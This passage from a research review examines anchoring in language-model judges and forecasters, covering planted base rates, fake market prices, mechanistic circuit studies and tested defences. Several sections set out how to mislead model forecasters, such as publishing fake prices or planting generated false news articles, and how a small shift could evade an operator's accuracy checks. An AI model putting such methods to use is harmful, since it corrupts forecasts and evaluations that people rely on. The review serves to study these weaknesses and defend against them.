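Every system in the table had the crowd estimate. Murphy reports that adding it substantially improved the agent's accuracy. The agent's 2.3-point lead over the estimate alone could be due to chance. The simpler agents scored slightly worse than they would have by repeating the estimate in their prompt. They evidently didn't copy it exactly, so they might sometimes depart from a false price too, but this experiment used only genuine prices.

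If genuine prices are well calibrated and a forecaster simply repeats the price it sees, shifting every price by some amount adds the square of that amount to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The crowd's index of 81.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.034. A shift of 30 percentage points would add 0.09 and cut the index to about 65. A shift of 10 points would add only 0.01 and cut the index to about 79, a drop no larger than the gaps between the systems in the table. An operator who watched only average accuracy could easily miss a shift of 10 points, especially if the attacker changed the price on a single question.

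Base rates mattered less to Murphy's agent. For the other 200 questions, which asked about data such as share prices, temperatures and chess rankings, Murphy supplied the historical base rate for that type of question. These base rates had a negligible effect on the agent, which could find better data by searching. A planted base rate might do little harm when a forecaster can look up the underlying figures. But Murphy's base rates were genuine, and a false one that contradicted the agent's other evidence might have had more effect.

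One of the agent's runs shows how quickly a base rate can gain and lose influence. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, the agent noted that renaming attempts usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and cut its estimate from 50% to 5%. It then found the US president's executive order and raised its estimate to 65%. Its final forecast was 28%, because the site's maps were static images that might take years to update. The site did not change the name by the deadline.

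In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt called "Base Rate First + Chain of Thought", which told the model to start from a base rate and then adjust for the particular case. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment also adjusted from a starting point, and they adjusted too little. Starting from a base rate is sensible if the base rate is right, but a model that took a false one from a planted document would start in the wrong place.

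### Moving a price or faking one

An attacker could change the real market price by trading, but that costs money, and other traders can profit by correcting the price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of prediction markets about personal goals, cites evidence that attempted manipulation can make prices more accurate by attracting informed traders. It adds that this requires informed traders who are willing to trade. Even active markets have biases, such as overpricing unlikely outcomes, and these biases grow when the outcome is further in the future.

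*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a betting market on an election, with traders who differ in expertise, budget and private information. Prices tended to regulate themselves across a broad range of settings. The paper also studies when, and for how long, a very well-funded trader with a biased view can distort the price. Even a brief distortion could mislead a model forecaster that reads the price only once.

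Faking a market price probably costs less than moving the real one. An attacker could publish a web page that lists an event at 60% when the market price is 20%. Traders can't profit by correcting the page, because the market price hasn't moved. The attack works only if the forecaster reads the page and doesn't check the market.

Murphy's agent could look up the previous 60 days of prices for questions from two of the markets. The price history did not seem to add anything useful to web search, perhaps because the model could not interpret it, though a sudden jump might in principle be a sign of interference.

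A forecaster can also receive a wrong number without an attack. One ForecastBench question asked whether a French town would be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast, but supplied a temperature of 14.4°C from ten days earlier. The temperature on the forecast day was 11.7°C. Murphy's system looked up the right figure, but a forecaster that relied on the supplied one would have used the wrong threshold.

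### False news and trusted figures

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a model forecaster a false base rate or market price and measures how far its forecast moves. The danger is inferred from how heavily forecasters rely on these numbers. The closest evidence from an attack comes from Lu and Zhang, who planted news articles instead of individual numbers.

The researchers' forecasters searched 17.4 million news articles, kept those that seemed relevant, and took the median of five forecasts. For each question, the researchers had a language model write realistic articles supporting one answer and added them to the collection. These articles could not mention the question, probabilities or prediction markets. As a control, they added balanced articles on the same topics.

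The table shows the effect of five articles per question. "Flipped" is the share of forecasts starting below 50% that moved above it.

| Forecaster | Average shift, balanced articles | Average shift, false articles favouring yes | Flipped, balanced | Flipped, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.6 points | +21.5 points | 30% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to stress base rates | +7.0 points | +29.0 points | 23% | 77% |
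| Hermes-3-8B | +2.9 points | +15.7 points | 32% | 76% |

The control matters because even balanced articles raised the forecasts. One model's average forecast rose from about 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the questions resolved yes. These models seem to have treated news coverage itself as evidence that something would happen. The false articles raised forecasts by 13 to 22 points more than the balanced ones did.

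A single false article flipped 56% of the forecasts from the standard Qwen version. For the question of whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, that version gave a probability of 15% without false articles and 95% with five. The market price was 9%. The average shift was almost the same whether the articles were attributed to major news agencies or obscure sites.

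Telling the model to weigh base rates heavily did not protect it. The version with that instruction moved further than the standard one, but it also had a stricter relevance filter, which Lu and Zhang blame for the difference. The filter removed genuine articles at a higher rate than false ones, so about 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten in the standard version. In the case studies, the models dismissed the base rate and cited the false articles as recent confirmed developments.

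Accuracy was again a poor guide to whether an attack had succeeded. When the researchers pushed the standard version towards "no", its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217 because most of the questions resolved no.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of a planted number, because the false articles contained invented events and quotations as well as figures, such as Tether's reserves falling from over $20 billion to $10 billion. The forecasters had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less easily misled. None of the forecasters saw market prices, so we don't know whether a genuine price of 9% would have weakened the effect of the Tether story or a false price of 90% would have strengthened it.

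Jhang's anchoring test provides some evidence about stronger models. Random numbers hardly moved the estimates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-6.1-sol. When the same numbers were attributed to a reliable source, the anchoring index rose by 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.46 for gpt-6.1-sol. Changing the anchor then shifted both models' estimates by almost half as much as the anchor changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning showed no clear increase in the index.

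A trusted figure might influence a forecast more, because a model can't recall the outcome of a future event. But a forecaster that searches the web might find evidence against a false number.

### Do human forecasters anchor on the crowd?

Evidence about human forecasters is less direct than the courtroom experiments. *Crowds Believe in You* cites research showing that social influence can reduce the independence that makes crowds accurate. It also notes that market prices sometimes react too little to new information. Differences in traders' beliefs and limits on their wealth can cause this underreaction even if traders aren't anchoring on the previous price.

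*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' biases had spread to the community forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Community forecasts tended to move in the direction of the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for their shared movement towards the truth. People and models both respond to new evidence, so their forecasts can converge without either influencing the other.

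The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size it tested for. Metaculus forecasters may also be harder to influence than most people. Their community Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model (lower is better), so they had little reason to defer to it.

Even if a few forecasters had copied a model, the community forecast might not have changed noticeably, because Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Taking the median of several answers from one model offers less protection. Lu and Zhang's forecasters took the median of five answers, but the same model gave all five after reading the same false articles.

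## What happens inside a model when an anchor works?

A low prior score might lead a judge to find more faults in an essay, or it might change only the score the judge gives and not its assessment of the essay. Psychologists have debated similar possibilities in people for decades. With language models, researchers can also read and change the internal calculations directly.

### Theories of anchoring in people

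The oldest theory, insufficient adjustment, comes from Tversky and Kahneman. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it until they reach the first value that seems plausible. For example, someone who would believe any length between 1,000 and 2,000 km for a river would stop near 2,000 if they started from 4,000 km, and near 1,000 if they started from 100 km.

If the insufficient adjustment model is right, people who have less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time in any of them. They conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model, but they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach.

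The best evidence among the four studies comes from the one that limited the time for each of Jacowitz and Kahneman's classic questions, which found anchoring but no effect of time. Two of the others used unusual response formats and found patchy or no anchoring, so there was little for time pressure to strengthen. In the river-length study, the hurried group took a median of 124 seconds but mostly answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, while the others took 266 seconds to answer nearly all of them. Both groups therefore spent roughly nine seconds per river, and the hurried group did not report feeling more pressure.

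For some years psychologists applied this theory only to anchors that people supply themselves, such as 0°C when estimating the freezing point of vodka. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, reported that people adjust from such anchors but not from uncertain ones that someone else provides. A planted number is the second kind of anchor. Later researchers dropped the distinction.

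Selective accessibility was the leading explanation for anchors that people are given. On this theory, a person asked whether a criminal sentence should be above or below nine months first considers whether nine months could be right, and so recalls facts that fit it. Those facts are still fresh when the person chooses a sentence. In the same research programme as the dice experiment, a high sentencing demand brought incriminating arguments to mind, which supports this account.

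More recent tests do not support the selective accessibility theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then gave an example of the same category. The theory implies that the examples should have matched the anchor, but they did not. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

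According to the third theory, scale distortion, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem without changing beliefs about the object. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they give a higher figure for the Eiffel Tower even though they picture the same tower. If this theory is right, a more recent number on the same scale should override the anchor.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 participants in Prague. Participants compared the sizes of 13 objects with random numbers from 1 to 1,000, generated on a slot-machine-like display, before estimating any of the sizes in metres. Twelve other questions therefore separated each anchor from its estimate. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest still raised the estimate by 234 metres on average. The most recent number on the same scale was usually the participant's own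 estimate for the previous object, and its effect was much smaller and less reliable. Scale distortion does not easily explain why the earlier anchor had the larger effect, though it may still account for the small influence that one estimate sometimes has on the next.

Bystranowski and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the evidence favoured neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion, and that each might explain some cases. They also describe numeric priming, an older idea with few supporters now, in which a number just seen comes to mind more easily as an answer.

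### What the score probabilities show

Developers can read the probabilities that some models, including GPT-4.1, assign to each possible next piece of text. Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded these probabilities as GPT-4.1 wrote the first digit of its score for a piece of creative writing. This was the piece whose average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a low prior score.

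Without the metadata, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 had 0.074. With it, the probability of a 5 fell to 0.000 and that of a 4 rose to 1.000. Whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 hardly mattered, since each extra point changed the probability of a 4 by about 0.0002.

GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the presence of the metadata, not the size of the prior score. If it had started at the prior score and adjusted upwards, it should have ended lower after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Numeric priming doesn't fit either, because none of the prior scores began with a 4. All four were below the pass mark of 4.0, so GPT-4.1 may have taken any failing score as a sign that the text had some flaw and withheld full marks. A passing prior score, such as 4.5, would help test this explanation.

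The measurement is coarse, though. An average of 4.36 means the scores had decimals, so the prior score could have affected the digits after the decimal point without changing the first digit.

The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models, which did not clearly show the same pattern. The average score from Llama-3.2-3B fell by 0.12, and its probability of a 4 fell from 0.995 to 0.977. The scores from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B moved by less than 0.02, and their probabilities did not noticeably change. The size of the prior score made little difference to these two models' scores, but that would be true of any judge unaffected by prior scores.

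GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summarisation task, where each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.267. The results are close to what we'd expect if the model moved its score a fixed fraction of the way towards the prior score. With a fraction of 26.7%, the four prior scores, which average 2.475, should lower the baseline of 4.245 to about 3.77, and the actual average was 3.82. So the model seems to have reacted to the mere presence of a score on one text and to its size on another. With only one text of each kind, we can't tell what determines which reaction occurs.

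### How much does the anchor contribute to the prompt?

Another approach is to remove parts of the prompt and record how the probabilities change. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo divides each prompt into four fields: a scene (such as a roulette wheel stopping), a comparison question, an estimation question, and the anchor. Including or omitting each field gives 16 possible prompts, from empty to full. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculates how likely the model is to give each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%.

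The anchor's contribution to an answer is its Banzhaf value, a measure first devised for voting power. This is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor is added, taken over all eight combinations of the other three fields being present or absent. Because the method tries every combination, it needs no sampling.

The anchor field's contribution often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor usually raised the estimate, but the field's average contribution was smaller than with a low anchor. In Gemma-2B and Phi-2, a high anchor mostly increased both.

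Part of the disagreement probably arises because the study averages the contributions over all 101 answers. Suppose a high anchor adds one unit to the log-probability of "60%" and subtracts one unit from that of "10%". The estimate rises, but the two changes cancel in the average. The average mainly measures whether the anchor makes percentage answers more likely in general, not whether it favours high ones. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found an internal mechanism.

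### An effect in the early layers

To find a mechanism, researchers have to change the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates internal values, called activations, for every piece of the text. Huang and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to study the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions where the model had shown anchoring.

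The researchers ran each question three ways. In the clean run, the model read the normal prompt, and they saved its activations. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the important words, including the anchor and the subject of the question, which changed the probabilities of the answer. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the saved activation for one piece of text at one layer. The closer this brought the probabilities to those of the clean run, the more that activation mattered.

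The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but generally no more than the subject of the question did. Their influence appeared only before the middle layers. The model's first answer, about whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, had almost no influence. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens while the model is still working out the basic meaning of the text.

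Another possible explanation is that models pass information from earlier words to later ones as they go through the layers. Once the anchor's influence has reached the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, restoring the activation at the anchor's own position would do little, even if later layers were still using the information. The result therefore shows where the model reads the anchor, which may not be where the anchor changes the answer.

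### Tracing the pathway

Owusu and colleagues tried to trace every step from the anchor to the answer in the two Qwen and two Llama models whose estimates moved towards a slot machine's number. Each question had nine options and the model answered with a single letter, so its answer depended on the scores it gave nine letters at one point in the text. The control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of Xs that took up exactly as many tokens, which kept the two prompts aligned so that the researchers could swap activations between them.

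They measured the competition between two of the letters, using the model's raw scores for them, called logits:

m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the answer that matches the anchor

When m falls, the anchor's answer has become more likely relative to the correct one. A high anchor lowered m by 0.31 on average in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, equivalent to cutting the odds of the correct answer against the anchor's answer by about a quarter. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered m by 7.10, equivalent to dividing those odds by more than 1,000. The measure usually tracked the shift in the model's overall estimate, but only weakly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high anchors (correlation 0.18).

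The researchers then treated each model as a network of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and processing blocks, which work on one position at a time. The connections between these components are the network's edges. For every edge, they estimated how much m would change if the edge carried its value from the anchored prompt instead of the control prompt. Testing each edge separately would take too long, so they multiplied the difference between the two values by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a small change in the edge's value. The most accurate version of the method averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

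The edges with the highest estimates form a candidate circuit. To check it, the researchers ran the control prompt but replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value from the anchored prompt. They measured how much of the unanchored behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m when anchored) / (m in the control − m when anchored)

Suppose m is 2 in the control and −1 when anchored. If keeping the circuit gives 1.4, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3, or 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit preserved nothing, and 1 means it preserved everything.

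Over a range of circuit sizes, the best edge-based method had an average faithfulness of 0.92 to 0.97. Methods that selected whole nodes scored 0.36 to 0.71, and random edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33. Edges allow a finer selection than nodes, so they should have some advantage. Still, the result suggests that no single component is responsible for anchoring and that a defender could not stop it by switching one off.

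The circuits for low and high anchors shared 66–71% of their edges when each contained 5% of the network. The table shows how well circuits of that size worked on the anchors used to find them, and how well circuits from elsewhere worked in their place. The last column uses the circuit from the other version of the same model, before or after instruction tuning.

| Model and anchor | Own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
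|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, low and high anchors seem to use much the same pathway, since either circuit could replace the other with almost no loss. The circuits were less interchangeable in the instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the high-anchor circuit overshot by 74% on low anchors, and the low-anchor circuit recovered less than half of the effect of high ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the high-anchor circuit did twice as well on low anchors as the low-anchor circuit did, which shows that the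 edge estimates are only approximate.

Instruction tuning also changed which edges mattered. The base and tuned versions shared about 65% of their selected edges, but a circuit from one version often failed in the other when the anchor was low. Circuits usually transferred better with high anchors, and larger circuits transferred well in every case. A developer who weakened the anchoring pathway in a base model would therefore have to check the pathway again after further training.

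The pathway was in different layers in different model families. In the Llama models, the important edges were concentrated in the earlier layers, and edges past the middle mattered much less. In the Qwen models, the important edges were mostly in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues had examined only a Llama model, so their finding that anchoring is shallow may not apply to other families.

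### Weakening a few attention heads

Takenami and colleagues had earlier studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (published in Japanese), Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it by intervening inside the model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is about four times the size of the models in the circuit study. One copy played a seller who opened with an anchoring price, and another played a buyer with a target price.

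The researchers looked for attention heads in the buyer that attended more to the seller's price than to the buyer's own target, and that did so less when the prompt warned the buyer about anchoring. They cut the output of the top 10 heads, out of the model's 2,560, to 1% of its normal strength. The buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays the most it was meant to accept, and below 0 if it pays more.

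| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Anchoring seller |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 |
| Ten random heads weakened | −0.10 | −0.56 |
| Ten selected heads weakened | −0.03 | −0.42 |

Weakening the selected heads improved the buyer's result against an anchoring seller, while weakening random heads did not. Scores on two general tests of ability hardly changed. This is causal evidence that the selected heads contribute to the outcome, but they account for only a small part of the anchoring. The anchoring tactic still lowered the altered buyer's result by 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the unchanged buyer. Results varied widely across the 130 test negotiations, so a difference that small could be chance. The altered buyer also did slightly better against an ordinary seller, so it may simply have bargained harder in general.

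### What this implies for large judges

These experiments show that an irrelevant number can affect a model's answer through identifiable pathways, and that researchers can change the answer by intervening on those pathways. They don't show that a large judge uses the same pathways when it reads a prior score. Owusu and colleagues always included the anchor among the nine options, so part of their circuit may just match a number in the prompt to the same number in the list. Such matching doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 moved to a 4 after prior scores that began with 1, 2 or 3.

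These findings call for caution, because a model can evidently have a pathway for anchoring in one task and show little anchoring in another. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B anchored on the slot machine's number, and the researchers traced the pathway in each. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, a prior score had no detectable effect on its average score. Outsiders also can't run these tests on GPT-4.1 or Claude, because the tests require access to the model's internal values, which only the developers have.

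None of the human theories has strong support from the model experiments. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, because words like "higher" influence the model early and automatically. But they did not show the theory's central claim, that the anchor makes the model retrieve facts that fit it. Insufficient adjustment could explain the steady pull on GPT-4.1's summarisation scores, but not the sudden switch from 5 to 4 on the creative writing. That switch is easier to explain if the judge treated the failing score as evidence about the text. A slot machine's number provides no such evidence, so models may well anchor for more than one reason.

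A judge's written comments could help distinguish the theories. If a low prior score works through selective accessibility, the comments should mention more faults, but if it works through scale distortion, they should stay the same while the score falls. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected a short rationale with every score, which would allow a first comparison. But a judge that gives its score first may write comments to justify it, so a fair test would collect the comments before the score.

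## Do warnings, step-by-step reasoning or extra estimates remove the effect?

The surest defence against a planted number is to keep it away from the judge, but that isn't always practical. A forecaster needs base rates, and a second reviewer may need to know what the first one concluded. Several easier defences leave the number in view and are meant to reduce its influence. Some have worked on particular tasks, but none has worked reliably, and a few have strengthened the effect.

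### Warnings and comparison cases for people

Warning people about anchors does little to protect them, according to research reviewed by Rachlinski and colleagues. Later evidence supports this. FORRT's replication atlas entry *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to repeat a 2006 study by Epley and Gilovich. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence against the idea that a warning makes people adjust further from anchors they supply themselves. This is only indirect evidence about planted numbers, which come from someone else. Röseler and colleagues (2024) found that anchoring itself was robust but urged caution about factors said to strengthen or weaken it, including warnings.

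Rachlinski and colleagues tried giving judges better numbers instead. They suspected that anchors distort a judge's sense of scale, so a few realistic awards might restore it. They asked 242 judges at a conference in Ohio to set pain-and-suffering damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit his car. In some versions, the teacher mentioned a television court show on which a similar victim had received $150,000 or $10 million. According to the file, the judge had ruled this remark irrelevant.

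Half the judges also read about three awards that Ohio courts had upheld: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage. The table gives the median awards of the 226 judges who answered.

| | $150,000 mentioned | No figure | $10 million mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison awards | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
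| Comparison awards | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The comparison awards did not weaken the effect of the low figure, which reduced the median by $250,000 whether or not judges saw them. They appeared to cancel the effect of the high figure, but the high figure may not have had an effect in the first place. A test on the full range of awards found no clear difference between judges who saw $10 million and those who saw no figure.

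The comparison awards also raised the median by $250,000 among judges who saw no figure from the television show. The case most like the teacher's involved an amputated leg and had brought just over $1 million, so the judges may have moved towards that number. An operator who adds reference cases to steady a model judge could also be adding new anchors.

### Adding an opposing number

In a trial, the defence can answer the prosecutor's number with its own. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested how well this works with 475 German law students. The students read a detailed manslaughter file, including both sides' closing speeches, and chose a prison sentence. The researchers varied the two demands and which side spoke first. Speaking order made no difference, so the table combines the results for both orders. The last column gives the standard deviation of the prison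 sentences in each order.

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 88.7 months | 14 and 21 |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.7 months | 27 and 26 |
| 153 months | 27 months | 85.2 months | 31 and 28 |

Raising the prosecution's demand by four years added 14 months to the average sentence, and lowering the defence's demand by four years more than reversed the increase. However, individual sentences varied much more when the demands were far apart, even though the midpoint between the demands was 90 months in both the first and last rows. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, instead of each student averaging the two.

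An opposing number can therefore correct the average of many verdicts without making any single verdict more reliable. That is little help to one defendant, or to a student whose essay goes to one judge. The experiment also had no group that saw neither demand, so we can't tell whether opposing demands returned the average to what it would have been without them.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on GPT-4, using questions from the forecasting game Play the Future. One question asked for the Sunday afternoon temperature in Ottawa and gave the previous Sunday's, 68°F. GPT-4 answered 68 when it saw no prediction from another player. It answered about 61 when shown a prediction of 60 and about 76 when shown a prediction of 76, even when told to reason step by step. When shown both predictions, it answered 68.5.

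On eight of the 12 questions of this kind, one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other was below it, and showing both brought GPT-4 back close to that answer. On the other four, both predictions were on the same side of the original answer, and showing both left GPT-4 far from it. For example, GPT-4 answered one of these four questions with 6 when shown no prediction and 10 when shown both.

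This makes opposing numbers less useful as a defence. To choose a number that offsets the planted one, a defender must already know roughly what the right answer is, and would then have little need for the judge. An attacker who can plant two numbers could also put both on the same side of the right answer.

### Telling a judge to disregard the score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on the summarisation task where an earlier score had lowered GPT-4.1's marks. In one, they told the model to analyse each rubric criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. For each version, they made 100 calls without metadata and 100 with each prior score (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

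The slope in the table is how much the new score changes for each extra point in the prior score. The last two columns show the new scores estimated from that slope for the lowest and highest prior scores, assuming the relationship is linear.

| Prompt | No metadata | With metadata | Shift | Slope | After 1.0 | After 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
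| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 4.05 | 4.03 |

Neither change reduced the average shift. The warning raised the average score with metadata from 3.817 to 4.043, just above the pass mark of 4.0, but it raised scores without metadata by even more. An operator who checked only the scores with metadata could therefore mistake the warning for a success. To measure a defence properly, an operator has to run the new prompt both with and without the number.

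The warning also reduced the slope to almost zero, so GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same score whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The metadata could still have lowered every score, because the slope compares only prompts that contain a prior score and cannot detect a drop that is the same for all of them. Similarly, if a teacher took half a mark off every resubmitted essay without looking at its previous mark, a graph of new marks against old ones would be flat and would not show the deduction.

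The anchoring index has the same problem, because it is zero when the high and low anchors shift the answer equally in the same direction. A test therefore needs a condition with no number. The flat slope here also covers only failing scores, so we can't infer from it how the warned judge would respond to a planted 4.8.

The warning seems to have spread the harm more evenly across prior scores. By the straight-line estimates, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the answer by about 0.8 points under the standard prompt and 0.45 with the warning. A prior score of 3.9 barely lowered the answer under the standard prompt but lowered it by nearly half a point with the warning.

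Step-by-step analysis increased the average shift, mainly because the score without metadata rose while the average with metadata barely changed. But it made GPT-4.1 much more sensitive to the size of the prior score. A prior score of 1.0 now lowered the score by about 1.4 points. This may be because a longer analysis gives the model more opportunity to look for faults that would explain a very low mark. This was a fairly weak test of reasoning, though, because replies grew only from 118 to 169 tokens (short pieces of text). All these results come from one text and one model.

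### The same warning on compliance labels

The warning worked better when the earlier verdict was a label. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same two instructions on their compliance data. On the 219 samples where they had planted a random wrong label, accuracy fell by 7.76 percentage points under the standard prompt and by 5.48 with step-by-step analysis, but did not fall with the warning. The 95% interval for the warning runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 4.6, so some harm could remain.

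GPT-4.1 also judged the 222 samples that the old classifier had got wrong, with its wrong answer in the metadata. The warning looks less useful when both groups are combined. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 441.

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong label shown | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

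The warning prevented more than half of the loss and used only about 6% more tokens on the scoring task. Nearly all the remaining loss came from the classifier's real mistakes. These may be harder to reject than random labels because a mistake one model has made is more likely to be plausible to another.

One explanation may account for the results on both scores and labels. On the summarisation task, the warning stopped the size of the prior score from influencing the judge, but the presence of the metadata still lowered the judge's scores. A wrong label does harm mainly by pulling the judge towards one particular answer, and the warning seems to reduce that kind of influence. If so, a warning should help most when an attacker plants a specific verdict, and least when any sign of an earlier failure makes the judge stricter. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

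### Other instructions and retraining

Lou and Sun tested four instructions meant to reduce the influence of the other players' predictions. They told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to set out general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review and correct their reasoning. The models answered each of the 12 questions 30 times with each prediction. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how far the answers moved as a share of the gap between the two predictions, averaged over the questions.

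| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 78% |
| Reason step by step | 89% | 89% |
| State principles first | 92% | 85% |
| Ignore the prediction | 89% | 88% |
| Review the reasoning | 87% | 80% |

None of the instructions clearly helped either model. Some reliance on the predictions could be reasonable, since they came from people described as experts and might have contained useful information, but not when the prompt said to ignore them. The wording of that instruction may have contributed to the models' reliance on the predictions by repeating that they came from an expert.

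Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of defences on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a question as anchored if the planted number's effect was both statistically clear and fairly large. Without any defence, 34.7% of questions were anchored for Llama and 40.0% for Qwen. Asking the models to think carefully raised the shares slightly, to 36.8% and 43.0%. Giving them a second chance to improve their answers raised the shares to 38.4% and 48.0%.

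Adding useful background knowledge made no overall difference to Qwen but raised Llama's share of anchored questions to 50.5%. The share rose most for irrelevant numbers such as the slot machine's, from 29.0% to 62.2%. Fine-tuning (further training) on unbiased conversations reduced the overall share by only 1.4 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, which is only a few questions in a dataset of 100.

A two-stage prompt that made the model set its own standard for a good answer before giving one worked best. It cut the share of questions on which anchors affected Llama to 24.7%. Qwen's share stayed at about 40% because the prompt made it less susceptible when it first had to compare the answer with the anchor, but more susceptible to irrelevant numbers, which affected half the questions instead of 35%.

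### Do reasoning models resist better?

Models trained to reason at length might resist anchoring better than ordinary models told to think step by step. Huang and colleagues found the lowest rates of anchoring in the two reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-235B (22% of questions) and DeepSeek-R1 (25%). The rate reached about 60% in the smallest models, but it was only 27.3% in GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. DeepSeek-R1 was also slightly more susceptible than GPT-4o to irrelevant numbers (15.0% against 12.8%), so whether a model is trained to reason explains little of the difference among large models.

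Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor had little effect. They suggest that reasoning brings in other information, which dilutes the anchor's influence. Another possible explanation is that the model mentions the anchor less when it can already answer the question without it.

The main experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges, of which only DeepSeek-R1 was built mainly for reasoning. It was no less affected by an earlier score than average. The earlier score lowered its marks by 0.269, compared with an average of 0.247 across all eight judges. Newer reasoning models may do better.

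Reasoning seems most useful when a problem has an answer that the model can work out. In one of Jhang's later tests, four models had to combine a base rate with new evidence. Their average error fell from 5.05 percentage points when they answered directly to 0.76 when they wrote out the arithmetic. An essay grade can't be calculated this way. This could explain why reasoning models don't resist anchors when they score a text but do resist them on estimation questions and in Takenami and colleagues' simulated price negotiations, where the buyer has a target price to return to.

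### Asking for several estimates

Another defence is to ask the model for several answers and average them. Jhang asked for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by the probability the model assigned to it, and took the weighted average. In one example with no anchor, gpt-6.1-sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher was also a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

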